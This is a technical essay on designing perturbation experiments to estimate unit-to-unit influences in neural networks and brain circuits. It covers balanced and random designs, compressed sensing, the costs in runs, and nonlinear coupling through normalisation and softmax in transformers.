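| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −4.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

These runs again give 2 for A and −1 for B, but −1.5 for C. Averaged over all eight runs, the estimate for C is 0. Reversing the signs of A, B and C leaves the product AB unchanged because two minus signs cancel. The interaction therefore raises C's estimate in one set of runs and lowers it in the other.

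Sign reversal cancels interactions between an even number of units but not between three, because the product of three reversed signs is also reversed. Suppose an eight-run design for four units sets D = ABC. Reversing every sign gives −D = −ABC, which is the same rule, so the reversed runs are the original eight in a different order and D is still aliased with the three-way interaction.

Yates's pea trial used the two sets of four patterns as its blocks. Half the blocks contained plots with nitrogen alone, phosphate alone, potash alone and all three. The other half contained an untreated plot and plots with each pair of fertilizers. This let him test eight combinations in blocks of four plots, but it mixed the three-way interaction with differences between blocks. Calculations from his totals show that potash lowered the yield by 5.9 pounds per plot in the first kind of block and by 2.1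 in the second. The interaction between nitrogen and phosphate affects each of these estimates but cancels in their average, 4.0. In this trial, though, noise could also explain the gap between the two estimates.

For a network, running a pattern and its reversal on the same input is safest. If the interaction differs between inputs, the errors from runs on different inputs won't cancel exactly.

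### Balanced patterns

The choice of patterns determines where interactions appear in the map. Balanced designs make the settings of every pair of units exactly uncorrelated, which removes cross-talk if the effects are additive. Many of these designs come from Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1 and −1 in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. Arranging four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a two-by-two square and reversing every sign in one copy gives a Hadamard matrix with twice as many rows. Repeating this from a single +1 produces tables with 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two rows. One column is all +1s and gives the target's average, and each remaining column can hold one unit's settings, so a table with N rows can handle up to N − 1 units.

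Yates illustrates the benefit with a weighing problem. Suppose someone has to weigh seven light objects on a scale that also needs a zero reading. Weighing each object alone and taking one empty reading uses eight weighings, and each object's weight is the difference between two of them. The person could instead use eight weighings to weigh the objects in groups, so that each object is on the scale four times, and every other object is present in two of those four weighings and two of the other four. Each object's weight is then the difference between the average of the four weighings with it and the average of the four without it. The variance of this estimate is a quarter of what separate weighing gives.

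A balanced design therefore helps most when noise is the main problem and interactions are small. It needs at least as many runs as units, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to fully map a noiseless network. It also works best when each input receives the complete set of patterns. If different inputs receive different patterns, the inputs' own activity can disturb the balance unless the experimenter subtracts that activity.

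The weakness of these designs is that interactions between units distort the estimates of individual effects. In a Hadamard matrix made by repeated doubling, the product of any two columns is another column. With 4,095 units in 4,096 runs, every interaction between two units therefore adds its full value to the estimate for a third, and each estimate includes 2,047 interactions. Adding the reversed patterns removes these interactions from the estimates but doubles the number of runs.

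Plackett–Burman designs, published in 1946, spread each interaction over more of the main effects. According to IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design*, they typically have two levels and a number of runs that is a multiple of 4 but not a power of 2, such as 12. The main effects don't mix with each other, but they mix partially with two-factor interactions, according to JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs*.

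Gunter's simulated example shows how this works. He studied six factors in 12 runs and generated the response from three of them, X, A and B, with an interaction of 3 between X and B and random noise. The table compares the values he put in with the estimates from his design, calculated first without noise and then from his noisy responses:

| Factor | True influence | Estimate without noise | Estimate from noisy responses |
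|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| E | 0 | −1 | −1.2 |

The interaction raises or lowers the estimated effect of every factor outside the pair by a third of its value. No single estimate is off by the full 3, but three inactive factors appear to have small influences. To solve this, Gunter picked out the few strongest factors and analysed them together, which revealed that the effect of X depended on B. He notes that this works in a 12-run design if no more than four factors have appreciable effects. The approach could suit a first look at about ten units or groups of units, but it relies on most of them having very little effect.

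Spare columns in a design can also be used to estimate the experiment's error. IUPAC recommends assigning them to dummy factors, which change nothing in the experiment, so their estimated effects should be zero apart from noise. In a network with interactions, these estimates also include some aliased interaction effects.

### Fractional factorials

A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the possible combinations, and the experimenter decides in advance which effects will be aliases. The four-run design above is the smallest useful example. Statisticians grade these designs by resolution. At resolution III, some main effects are aliases of two-way interactions. At resolution IV, no main effect is an alias of a two-way interaction, but some two-way interactions are aliases of each other. At resolution V, no main effect or two-way interaction is an alias of any other main effect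 or two-way interaction. Pashley and Bind give the example of six factors in 32 runs, half of the 64 combinations, where each main effect is an alias only of a five-way interaction.

Experimenters choose a high-resolution design because interactions between many factors are usually smaller than main effects and two-factor interactions. This is a plausible starting assumption for a network, but trained networks may violate it.

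Fractional factorials are the right choice for measuring interactions within a small group of units, perhaps ten or fewer. They are impractical for a whole layer. A layer of 4,096 units has 8,386,560 pairs, and separating every pair's interaction would take at least that many runs.

Trials in living circuits may fail, and the lost runs can spoil a planned design. Pashley and Bind consider a three-factor experiment with one of the eight combinations missing. Dropping the run that differs from the missing one only in the first factor leaves six runs. The estimate for that factor then contains a third of each of two two-way interactions and a third of the three-way interaction. Using only four well-chosen runs aliases the estimate with the three-way interaction alone, but discards more data. Pashley and Bind point out that a regression program may drop the interactions it can't estimate without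 showing how this affects the remaining coefficients.

### Random signs and randomised balance

With random signs, the experimenter draws a new +1 or −1 for every unit in each run. A unit's sign matches the product of two other units' signs in about half the runs, so an interaction adds noise to the estimates instead of a fixed error to one unit's estimate. In the three-unit example, least squares on random patterns estimates C's influence as 0 on average, with a typical error of about 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of runs. This error is 0.15 after 100 runs, whereas the error of the four-run design stays at 1.5 however often the experimenter repeats the design.

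Random signs are the best default for a large layer, especially when every run uses a new input, the number of runs is uncertain, or the experimenter doesn't know which units interact. They also allow fewer runs than units if the experimenter accepts cross-talk or assumes that most influences are small. Because random patterns overlap by chance, the estimates are less precise than those from a balanced design of the same size.

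Fisher and William Gosset, who published as "Student", had a similar dispute about field layouts. Gosset preferred systematic arrangements because he thought their extra precision outweighed any theoretical lack of validity, while Fisher insisted on randomisation. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, sides with Gosset on one of the disputed layouts.

A perturbation experiment can have much of the advantage of both balanced and random designs. The experimenter repeats a balanced design, each time choosing at random, independently for each unit, whether to reverse all the signs in its column. The columns stay exactly uncorrelated, so cross-talk still cancels within each repetition. In the four-run example, C equals AB in about half the repetitions and −AB in the others, so its estimate switches randomly between 1.5 and −1.5 and averages zero. Unlike reversing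 every sign together, this also averages out three-way interactions, because each unit's sign changes independently. It takes several repetitions, since each one still has its full set of aliases.

Speed notes that Fisher never adequately settled what to do when randomisation produces a bad arrangement. With random signs, an arrangement is bad if two units receive almost the same settings throughout. The experimenter can calculate the correlations between all the units' settings before the first run and redraw the patterns if any correlation is too large. Redrawing doesn't bias the estimates as long as the rule depends only on the absolute size of the correlations and the experimenter applies it before seeing any responses.

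## How many runs are needed

The error in an estimated influence comes from cross-talk and from noise in the target. Suppose the experimenter adds +a or −a at random to each of n source units in each of N runs, and let t be the standard deviation of the noise in one reading of the target. The covariance formula averages y times dᵢ and divides by a², which gives:

estimate = wᵢ + (the sum, over every other unit k, of wₖ times the average of dₖdᵢ/a²) + (the average of e dᵢ/a²)

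The quantity dₖdᵢ/a² is +1 in runs where units k and i have the same sign, and −1 in the others. It has mean zero and variance 1, so its average over N runs has variance 1/N. The contributions of different units are uncorrelated, which means their variances add up:

variance = (the sum of the other units' squared influences)/N + t²/(N a²)

The difference in means has nearly the same variance. A larger perturbation reduces the noise term, as long as the network's response stays proportional to the perturbation, but it doesn't reduce cross-talk, because the other units' effects grow by the same factor. A balanced design removes cross-talk and leaves only the noise term, t²/(N a²).

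Perturbing one unit at a time avoids cross-talk, but each unit gets only N/n of the runs. If half of those runs use +a and half use −a, the variance is n t²/(N a²), n times that of the balanced design.

### A worked comparison

Take 100 source units that each have an influence of 0.1 on the target, and let N = 1,000 and a = 1. The squared influences of the other 99 units sum to 0.99. With noise of t = 1, the variance for random signs is 0.00099 + 0.001, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.045. The table gives the standard errors with and without noise:

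| Method | t = 1 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | 0.32 | 0 |
| Random signs, difference in means | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Random signs, least squares | about 0.033 | 0 |
| Balanced patterns | 0.032 | 0 |

With noise, the error of one-at-a-time perturbation is three times the influence, and the method would need about 50,000 runs to match the accuracy of the difference in means. Without noise, one-at-a-time perturbation gives exact values after 100 runs and a baseline. The difference in means has an error as large as the influence after 100 runs, and still has an error of 0.03 after 1,000.

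Least squares has a variance of roughly t²/((N − n)a²), so it is nearly as precise as a balanced design when runs greatly outnumber units, but imprecise when there are only slightly more runs than units. With 110 runs in the noisy example, its error is about 0.3, compared with 0.13 for the difference in means. Least squares becomes more precise than the difference in means at about 200 runs.

Comparing the formulas shows that simultaneous perturbation with random signs and a difference in means needs fewer runs than one-at-a-time perturbation if the typical effect of perturbing one other unit (the root mean square of the other influences, times a) is smaller than the noise t. In the example, that effect is 0.1, so simultaneous perturbation needs fewer runs if the noise is above 0.1.

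The variance formula also gives the number of runs needed for a chosen standard error s:

N = (the sum of the other units' squared influences + t²/a²)/s²

For an error of 0.025, which is a quarter of each influence in the example, this comes to about 3,200 runs. A balanced design would take 1,600, and perturbing one unit at a time would take 160,000. These numbers don't depend on how many targets the experimenter reads, because the experimenter can read all of them in every run.

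When results are averaged over many inputs, simultaneous perturbation has an advantage only if the target's unperturbed activity, which varies between inputs, stays in the data as noise. Suppose the network is noiseless, each run uses a new input, and the experimenter subtracts the target's unperturbed activity on that input. If each influence varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error after 1,000 runs is 0.032 when units are perturbed one at a time and 0.045 when they are perturbed together with random signs. Each additional unit perturbed in a run also adds the variation in its influence to the measurement.

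Cross-talk is smaller when few units have any influence. If only five of the 100 units have an influence of 0.1 and the rest have none, cross-talk adds an error of about 0.007 after 1,000 runs, instead of 0.031. Simultaneous perturbation is therefore worthwhile when readings are noisy or influences are sparse, but it may not be in a deterministic network where most units have an influence.

### Training from a single error signal

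Some methods for training networks use the same estimator with only one target, the network's error. Weight perturbation adds random noise to all the weights at once, and node perturbation adds it to the units. Both relate the change in the error to the noise that each weight or unit received.

In *A Study of Parallel Perturbative Gradient Descent*, Lippe and Alspector change all the weights at once by the same amount, each with a random sign. They then divide the resulting change in the error by each weight's own change. For small changes, this gives the derivative for that weight plus cross-talk, which is the sum of the derivatives for all the other weights, each with a random sign. Averaging over P perturbations divides the variance of the cross-talk by P.

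Cross-talk grows with the number of perturbed quantities. If 100 derivatives are equal, the error after one run is about ten times the size of each derivative, and it takes about 100 runs to reduce the error to that size. Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how much this slows training in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*. One of their simulated networks had 20 inputs and 25 outputs, so node perturbation added 25 random numbers per run and weight perturbation added 500. According to their formulas, ordinary gradient descent can train such a network roughly 25 times faster than node perturbation, which is roughly 20 times faster than weight perturbation.

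Werfel and colleagues conclude that perturbing everything at once scales no better with network size than perturbing weights or units one at a time. They could compute the error exactly, so their result agrees with the noiseless comparison above. They leave open whether one approach is faster by a constant factor.

Training can use much noisier estimates than an influence map can, because successive small updates average out the noise. When Werfel and colleagues made the updates small enough, all three methods learned at the same rate. Lippe and Alspector argue that one perturbation per update is usually best if the size of the updates is adjustable. In three of their four comparisons on a small error-correction problem, using seven perturbations per update took more total computation than using one. A map has no later updates to correct it, so the experimenter has to do all the averaging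 before using the map.

Harder training tasks may also need more averaging. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to sort small images into 200 classes. The network barely learned with one noise sample per update. They also tried averaging over 10, 30 or 100 samples. With 100, the best version learned almost as well per update as a network trained with exact derivatives, but it needed much more computation.

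That version perturbs one layer at a time. Dalm and colleagues found that, for the same number of noise samples in a network with three hidden layers, its estimates pointed closer to the true gradient than estimates from perturbing all the layers together. As in GEMINI, noise added to an early layer becomes correlated in later ones. This problem would also affect a map, which is a reason to perturb only the source layer, even though each layer then needs its own runs.

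Dalm and colleagues also tried training without any unperturbed runs. They compared two runs with different noise and related the difference in the error to the difference in the units' activities. Training was almost as good as with an unperturbed run. This method could help in a living circuit or an analogue chip, where the experimenter can't switch the noise off.

### Group testing

Estimating n unrelated influences by least squares takes at least n runs, even without noise. Far fewer runs can be enough if most of the influences are zero, because the experimenter then only has to find which few units matter and how much.

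Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology explains this with a puzzle about 64 coins, one of which is heavier than the rest. Weighing half the coins against the other half, then repeating with the heavier half, finds the coin in six weighings. However, each weighing depends on the result of the last, so this procedure suits a single target. Different targets in a neural network have different influential sources, so each would need its own sequence of groups. If the experimenter chooses random groups in advance, the same runs can serve every target.

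Group testing uses yes-or-no results. The experimenter stimulates a group of source neurons and records whether the target responds. If responses are reliable and only excitatory, no response rules out the whole group, while a response means that at least one member has an effect. Testing overlapping groups then narrows down the candidates.

Perturbing a group gives little information if the group is too large for the density of connections. If 10% of the sources connect to the target, about 12% of random groups of 20 contain no connected neuron. If half of the sources connect, only about one group in a million contains none, so nearly every test produces a response. At 10%, groups of about seven split the results most evenly between response and no response.

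*Online neural connectivity estimation with ensemble stimulation* (2020) proposed group testing for mapping neural connections, with a calculation fast enough to run during an experiment on a large population. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) adapts the approach to unreliable responses. Let θᵢ be the probability that stimulating source i alone makes the target respond. The probability that the target responds to a group is then:

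1 − (the product of 1 − θᵢ over every source in the group)

If two sources have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, stimulating both produces a response with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The program searches for the probabilities that best fit all the responses so far. It then chooses the next stimulation, favouring groups whose predicted probability of a response is near 50% and sources whose probabilities are still uncertain. In this model, adding a source never makes a response less likely, so the model can't represent inhibition.

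### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing uses the size of each response, so it can estimate positive and negative influences. It has three steps:

1. Assume that only K of the n source units influence each target, with K much smaller than n. The experimenter doesn't need to know which ones.
2. Perturb a random subset of the units in each run and record the combined response.
3. Among all the maps that fit the responses, choose the one with the fewest nonzero influences.

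Searching directly for the map with the fewest nonzero influences would mean checking a huge number of combinations. Programs therefore usually minimise the sum of the influences' absolute values, which often gives the same map.

In an example with three units and two runs, the experimenter perturbs units 1 and 2 in one run and units 2 and 3 in the other, and the target rises by 1 both times. Influences of 0, 1 and 0 fit these results, but so do 1, 0 and 1, and infinitely many other sets. The absolute values sum to 1 in the first set and 2 in the second, so the program returns 0, 1 and 0. Minimising the sum of squares would give 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which spreads the influence over all three units. If the true influences were 1, 0 and 1, compressed sensing would give the wrong answer, and the experimenter could not detect the mistake from the two responses.

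Hu and Chklovskii (2012), in *Reconstruction of Sparse Circuits Using Multi-neuronal Excitation (RESCUME)*, estimate that finding the K units that matter among n takes about K log(n/K) runs, up to a constant factor. This is because there are roughly (n/K)^K ways to choose those units, and the information needed to identify one choice grows with the logarithm of that number. They simulated a neuron with 500 possible inputs, 30 of them real, and stimulated 50 at a time. In a noiseless example, compressed sensing recovered every weight in 200 runs, 60% fewer than one-at-a-time stimulation. Without the constant, the formula gives 30 × ln(500/30) ≈ 84 runs, so the constant matters when planning an experiment.

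Stimulating about a tenth of the neurons at once worked best, though the exact number made little difference. When Hu and Chklovskii added noise, compressed sensing again matched the error of one-at-a-time stimulation with 60% fewer runs. Stimulating the wrong neurons was the most damaging kind of noise, because the calculation then used the wrong patterns. Recording which neurons actually fired would fix this. The estimates also became considerably worse when a response grew faster than the sum of its inputs.

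They also simulated recordings that show only whether the target fires. These contain less information, so the experiment needs many more runs than there are source neurons. But stimulating one neuron at a time works even less well with such recordings, because only the strongest connections can make the target fire on their own. Stimulating several neurons together can push the target past its threshold and reveal weaker connections.

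For a layer of 4,096 artificial units, compressed sensing might need only several hundred runs if about 40 units influenced each target. This would be an exception, since perturbing many units at once need not reduce the number of runs in a deterministic network. It is unclear how often trained networks are sparse enough. Arora and colleagues' test with only the strongest tenth of the connections suggests that a few connections account for most of the influence. The others may still be nonzero, and many small influences would act as noise in the recovery.

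### A simulated network with loops

Navarro and Oweiss (2023), in *Compressive sensing of functional connectivity maps from patterned optogenetic stimulation*, tested the method on a simulated recurrent network of 1,000 spiking neurons, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. In the standard setup, they observed 200 of the neurons and stimulated a random tenth of those in each run. They read the targets' voltages immediately afterwards and compared the estimated connections with those built into the network.

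Performance was measured by recall, the share of real connections that the method finds, and precision, the share of reported connections that are real. With a connection probability of 10%, compressed sensing reached a recall above 90% with half the runs that single-neuron stimulation needed for similar performance. The advantage disappeared when the connection probability rose above 16%. Denser connections are harder to recover, and in this network they also increased background firing.

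Sparser networks generally needed fewer runs, but a network with a connection probability of only 2% produced many false positives. Navarro and Oweiss used the same setting for every network to control how strongly the calculation favours zeros, and it was too weak for this one. An experimenter therefore needs a rough idea beforehand of how dense the connections are, or a way to choose the setting from the data.

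Unreliable synapses were also a serious problem. When they failed to transmit about 50% of the time, finding 80% of the connections among the 200 observed neurons took 1,000 runs, so the runs needed were no longer fewer than the number of neurons. Specifying which neurons were excitatory and which were inhibitory improved the program's results in every condition, because it ruled out maps with the wrong signs.

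### Ensemble stimulation in brain slices

In *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025) applied compressed sensing to slices of mouse visual cortex. They used a hologram to split a laser beam into spots aimed at ten neurons, and recorded the current in one target neuron. They switched to a new group 30 times per second, used several laser powers, and randomly mixed in runs that stimulated a single neuron.

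A neural network separated responses that overlapped in time. A second program, CAVIaR, estimated the connections and inferred which of the stimulated neurons had fired in each run. In simulations, this inference greatly improved accuracy, which Triplett and colleagues measured as R², the share of the variation in the true connection strengths that the estimates explain. Standard compressed sensing never reached an R² of 0.95, even when given the true number of connections, because it can't distinguish a neuron that failed to fire from one with a weak connection.

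The largest speed-up also comes from simulation. In a population of 1,000 neurons with 10% connectivity, the new system reached an accuracy of 0.95 in 30 seconds, compared with more than 30 minutes for an older single-neuron method. The two methods differ in algorithm, stimulation rate (50 groups per second against 10 single neurons) and group size (20 neurons against one). The number of runs fell at least twelvefold, from more than 18,000 to about 1,500, and faster stimulation accounts for the remaining factor of five in the speed-up.

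With the same algorithm and rate in real slices, stimulating groups was about four times faster than stimulating single neurons, taking less than 200 milliseconds per candidate neuron instead of 800. Triplett and colleagues measured the time until each method's map agreed with its own final version, which shows how quickly the estimates settle but not whether they are correct. They also repeated each group up to three times at each power, although their simulations showed that using a new group in every run would have been faster.

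At 30 runs per second, 200 milliseconds allows six runs per candidate neuron. The experiment therefore used more runs than there were neurons, as did the simulation. The saving came from stimulating each neuron more often in the same time, as in the noisy example above, rather than from solving for more unknowns than runs.

Triplett and colleagues did not know the true connections in the slices, so they compared the map from groups with the map from single-neuron runs on the same cells. The table treats the single-neuron map as correct. PV and SST neurons are two types of inhibitory neuron, and pyramidal neurons are excitatory:

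| Source and target | Experiments | R² | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV to pyramidal | 14 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| SST to pyramidal | 9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Pyramidal to PV | 6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Pyramidal to pyramidal | 10 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The maps agreed very closely on the strong connections from PV neurons. For the two kinds of excitatory connection, they mostly agreed on which neurons were connected but much less on how strongly. Noise in the single-neuron map could explain some of the disagreement. But both maps came from CAVIaR, so comparing them would not reveal any error that it makes with both kinds of stimulation.

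Triplett and colleagues ran a more direct test with four paired recordings, which captured a source neuron's actual spikes as well as the target's response. They found no significant loss of accuracy in the inferred spikes when they stimulated ten neurons at once instead of one, but with only four pairs they could have missed a real difference. CAVIaR also predicted responses to groups of neurons that were not in the data used to fit it, with an average R² of 0.71 across the 14 PV experiments.

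### Screening groups of neurons in worms

Hallacy, Yonar and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed sensing-based approach identifies modular neural circuitry driving learned pathogen avoidance*, used far fewer runs than sources. They studied the worm *C. elegans*, which learns to avoid a harmful bacterium after several hours of exposure. After leaving a patch of the bacteria, worms hesitate at its edge before going back in. The target was the length of this delay rather than another neuron's activity.

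Hallacy and colleagues used 29 genetically modified lines of worms. In each line, green light silenced a different group of neuron types, and the groups covered 87 types in total. They silenced the neurons for two hours early in the exposure and measured how the delay changed. They then estimated 87 influences from the 29 results with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the influences' absolute values. The lasso selected four neuron types: AIY, SIA, AVK and MI.

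This result rested on little data, since only four lines had significantly longer delays and Hallacy and colleagues set the other 25 results to zero. Genetics also limited which neurons could be grouped, so the patterns were not random, and no calculation could have separated two neuron types that always appeared together. Removing any of several sets of up to five lines still gave the same four types, but Hallacy and colleagues' error analysis led them to expect at least one false positive.

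Hallacy and colleagues then silenced three of the four candidates more selectively, in worms that had never encountered the bacterium. Silencing either AIY or a cluster containing SIA and a related type lengthened the delay, but silencing AVK had no effect. A reviewer, whose comments the journal published with the article, said they should also have silenced these neurons in worms that had already learned to avoid the bacterium.

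Screening units in groups and then testing the flagged ones individually is a good use of a limited number of runs. Navarro and Oweiss point out that checking for false positives takes about as many single-neuron trials as there are real connections, while finding missed connections requires searching all the remaining neurons. They therefore suggest setting the recovery method to err toward reporting too many connections rather than too few.

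## How large a perturbation can be

Larger perturbations reduce the effect of noise only until the target's response stops being proportional to the perturbation. The size at which this happens depends on how many units change together.

A Taylor expansion describes how proportionality breaks down. Let f be the target's activity as a function of the source units. Adding d₁, d₂, …, dₙ to the units at an operating point x gives:

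f(x + d) = f(x) + (the sum of gₖdₖ over all units) + ½(the sum of hₖₖdₖ² over all units) + (the sum of hⱼₖdⱼdₖ over all pairs) + third-order terms

Here gₖ is the derivative with respect to unit k, an entry in the Jacobian. The curvature hₖₖ measures how fast that derivative changes as unit k moves, and the cross term hⱼₖ measures how fast it changes as unit j moves. Halving the perturbation halves the linear terms but quarters the second-order ones. When the perturbation is small enough, only the linear terms matter, so the combined effect is the sum of the units' separate effects.

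### Which errors cancel

With independent random signs, every second-order error cancels on average, because a product in the covariance formula averages to zero if any unit's sign appears in it an odd number of times. This removes the curvature terms (dₖ²dᵢ) and the cross terms (dⱼdₖdᵢ).

At third order, two kinds of term survive, because the products dᵢ⁴ and dᵢ²dₖ² are always positive. If every perturbation is +a or −a, the expected estimate is:

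gᵢ + a²(tᵢᵢᵢ/6 + half the sum of tᵢₖₖ over every other unit k) + terms of order a⁴

Here tᵢᵢᵢ is the third derivative with respect to unit i, and tᵢₖₖ is the third derivative taken once with respect to unit i and twice with respect to unit k. The tᵢᵢᵢ error also occurs when the experimenter moves unit i up and down alone. The sum has n − 1 terms and occurs only when other units change too.

An extreme example is y = x₁(x₂² + … + xₙ²), with every unit at zero. The derivative with respect to x₁ is zero, and changing x₁ alone doesn't change y. But if every unit changes by ±a, the sum in brackets always equals (n − 1)a², so x₁ appears to have an influence of (n − 1)a². For a = 0.1, that is 0.01 with one other unit and about 41 with 4,095 others. More runs don't change this estimate, which is a correct average over the applied patterns but is far from the derivative. In most networks the third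 derivatives have mixed signs and partly cancel.

Second-order terms cancel on average only if the perturbations are symmetric. If the experimenter can only raise units' activity, as with light that only excites neurons, each perturbation is 0 or +a. To second order, the estimate is then the derivative at the operating point where every unit is higher by a/2. Even with symmetric perturbations, second-order terms add noise in a finite set of runs, unless the experimenter pairs each pattern with its negative on the same input.

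### The joint length of a perturbation

A change that is safe for one unit may be unsafe when applied to every unit in a layer. The squared length of a perturbation is the sum of the squared changes, so changing n units by a each gives a perturbation of length a√n. Changing one unit by 0.1 moves the layer 0.1 from its operating point, while changing each of 4,096 units by 0.1 moves it 0.1 × 64 = 6.4.

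Suppose a target sums all 4,096 units, each with a weight of 1/64. Changing one unit by 0.1 shifts the target's input by about 0.0016. Changing every unit by 0.1, with random signs, typically shifts it by 0.1, 64 times as much.

Holding the per-unit size fixed keeps each unit's signal at full strength, but the joint length of the perturbation grows with the number of units. At 0.1 per unit, the joint length is 0.32 for 10 units and 3.2 for 1,000, so a test on 10 units is weak evidence of what happens with 1,000.

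Holding the joint length fixed at L avoids this problem, but each of the n units then changes by only L/√n. With 4,096 units and a joint length of 0.1, that is 0.0016 per unit. The noise term in the variance formula, t²/(Na²), becomes nt²/(NL²), so reaching the same noise error takes 4,096 times as many runs as it would if each unit changed by 0.1.

One-at-a-time perturbation gives the same variance if the experimenter perturbs each unit by the full length L. Simultaneous perturbation therefore reduces noise only if the layer tolerates a greater joint length than a single unit. This is plausible, since a change of 6.4 could push one unit far outside its normal range. If a single unit tolerates 0.5 and the layer tolerates 6.4, perturbing the units together cuts the noise variance by a factor of (6.4/0.5)², or about 164. The factor of 4,096 from the earlier formulas applies only if the safe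 size per unit is the same in both cases.

### A rectified target

The target y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows how joint changes flatten a response. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the target equals 1. Changes of ±0.1 to both sources give targets of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8, so each source has a slope of 1. With changes of ±0.8, the target would fall to −0.6 when both sources go down, but the rectifier holds it at zero. The table compares the slopes for x₁:

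| Size of change | x₁ changes alone | Both sources change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The Taylor expansion doesn't show this threshold, because every derivative after the first is zero at the starting point. Detecting it requires larger perturbations.

With more sources, the flattening begins at smaller changes. Suppose the target starts 1 above its threshold and has 100 sources, each with a weight of 1. Changing every source by ±0.1 typically shifts the target's input by about 1. The input falls below the threshold in about 16% of runs, which lowers the estimated slope to about 0.84. With 4,096 such sources, the estimate drops to about 0.56, although each source still has a slope of 1 when it changes alone.

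The slopes for all of a target's sources shrink by about the same proportion, so the sources stay in the same order of strength. Slopes shrink more for targets near a threshold than for targets far above it, which makes influences on different targets harder to compare.

### Units that share a denominator

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain steps in which every unit's output depends on all the others. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the formula:

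LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of all the units for that token, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the activations without subtracting the mean.

Changing one unit among thousands barely affects σ², but changing all of them by ±a raises it to about σ² + a². This multiplies every unit's gain by 1/√(1 + a²/σ²). The gain falls by about 0.5% when a is a tenth of σ, and by 29% when a equals σ. In a wide layer, nearly every random pattern has the same effect on σ², so the map shrinks almost uniformly. This is an example of the third-order error above, because one unit's effect depends on the squares of the others' changes.

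The gain also depends on the activations' original scale. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that normalising (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) gives the same result when ε is zero, so the derivative is ten times smaller for the larger numbers. A perturbation of fixed size therefore has a much larger effect on a token whose activations have little spread. In a test that shrank the spread to 0.004, the network's largest gain reached about 980.

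Trained models show this coupling. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes removing an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Only the final normalisation could respond, and its scale changed, which altered how the other components affected the output.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores z into positive weights that add up to 1, also has a shared denominator:

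pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/(the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all j)

The derivative of the weight pᵢ with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With two equal scores, each weight is 0.5 and this derivative is 0.25. Raising the second score by 2 lowers the first weight to 0.12 and its derivative to 0.10, although the first score hasn't changed.

Large changes can reverse the apparent direction of an influence. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall as one pushes the activations further along one direction. For example, suppose three tokens have scores of 2, α and 2α − 2, where α is the size of the push. The second token's probability is 0.12 at α = 0, 0.33 at α = 2, and 0.12 again at α = 4, while its score rises steadily. The scores before the softmax are therefore better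 targets for measuring influence than the probabilities.

### Where the coupling enters in a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) take turns reading from it and adding their results to it. The hidden units of an MLP are the usual sources for an influence map. Each one computes:

hₖ = φ(wₖ · u + bₖ)

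The vector u is the token's normalised input, wₖ and bₖ are learned, and φ is a nonlinear function. The hidden units for a token all read the same u and not each other, so adding something to one leaves the others unchanged. The table follows the perturbation from there:

| Step | What happens to the separate effects |
|---|---|
| MLP output weights and addition to the residual stream | They add exactly, at any size |
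| Next normalisation | All units of the same token share a denominator |
| Attention scores and softmax | Scores multiply two activations, and the tokens attended to share a denominator |
| Attention averaging, with weights held fixed | They add exactly |
| Hidden units of a later MLP | Each unit's curvature or threshold mixes the effects that reach it |
| Final projection to token scores | They add exactly, but a normalisation usually comes first |
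| Output softmax | All tokens in the vocabulary share a denominator |

If the target is an entry of the residual stream just after the MLP has added its result, each unit's influence on it is an output weight, so no experiment is needed. The original transformer normalised right after this addition, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that some variants normalise before each layer instead. In those variants, coupling starts when the next layer reads the stream.

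Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers computed from u. The hidden units are still independent if the experimenter perturbs the products, but perturbing both factors of a product makes those two factors interact.

### Early measurements in GPT-2

The first detailed measurements, now mainly of historical interest, are in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024). Heimersheim and Mendel rotated the last token's activation vector in an early layer of GPT-2 small, keeping its length constant, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence. The probabilities barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40°, a flat region they called an activation plateau. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial random activations.

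For comparison, adding ±a to every unit rotates the activation vector by an angle whose tangent is roughly a divided by the root mean square activation. If a is a tenth of the root mean square activation, the angle is about 6°.

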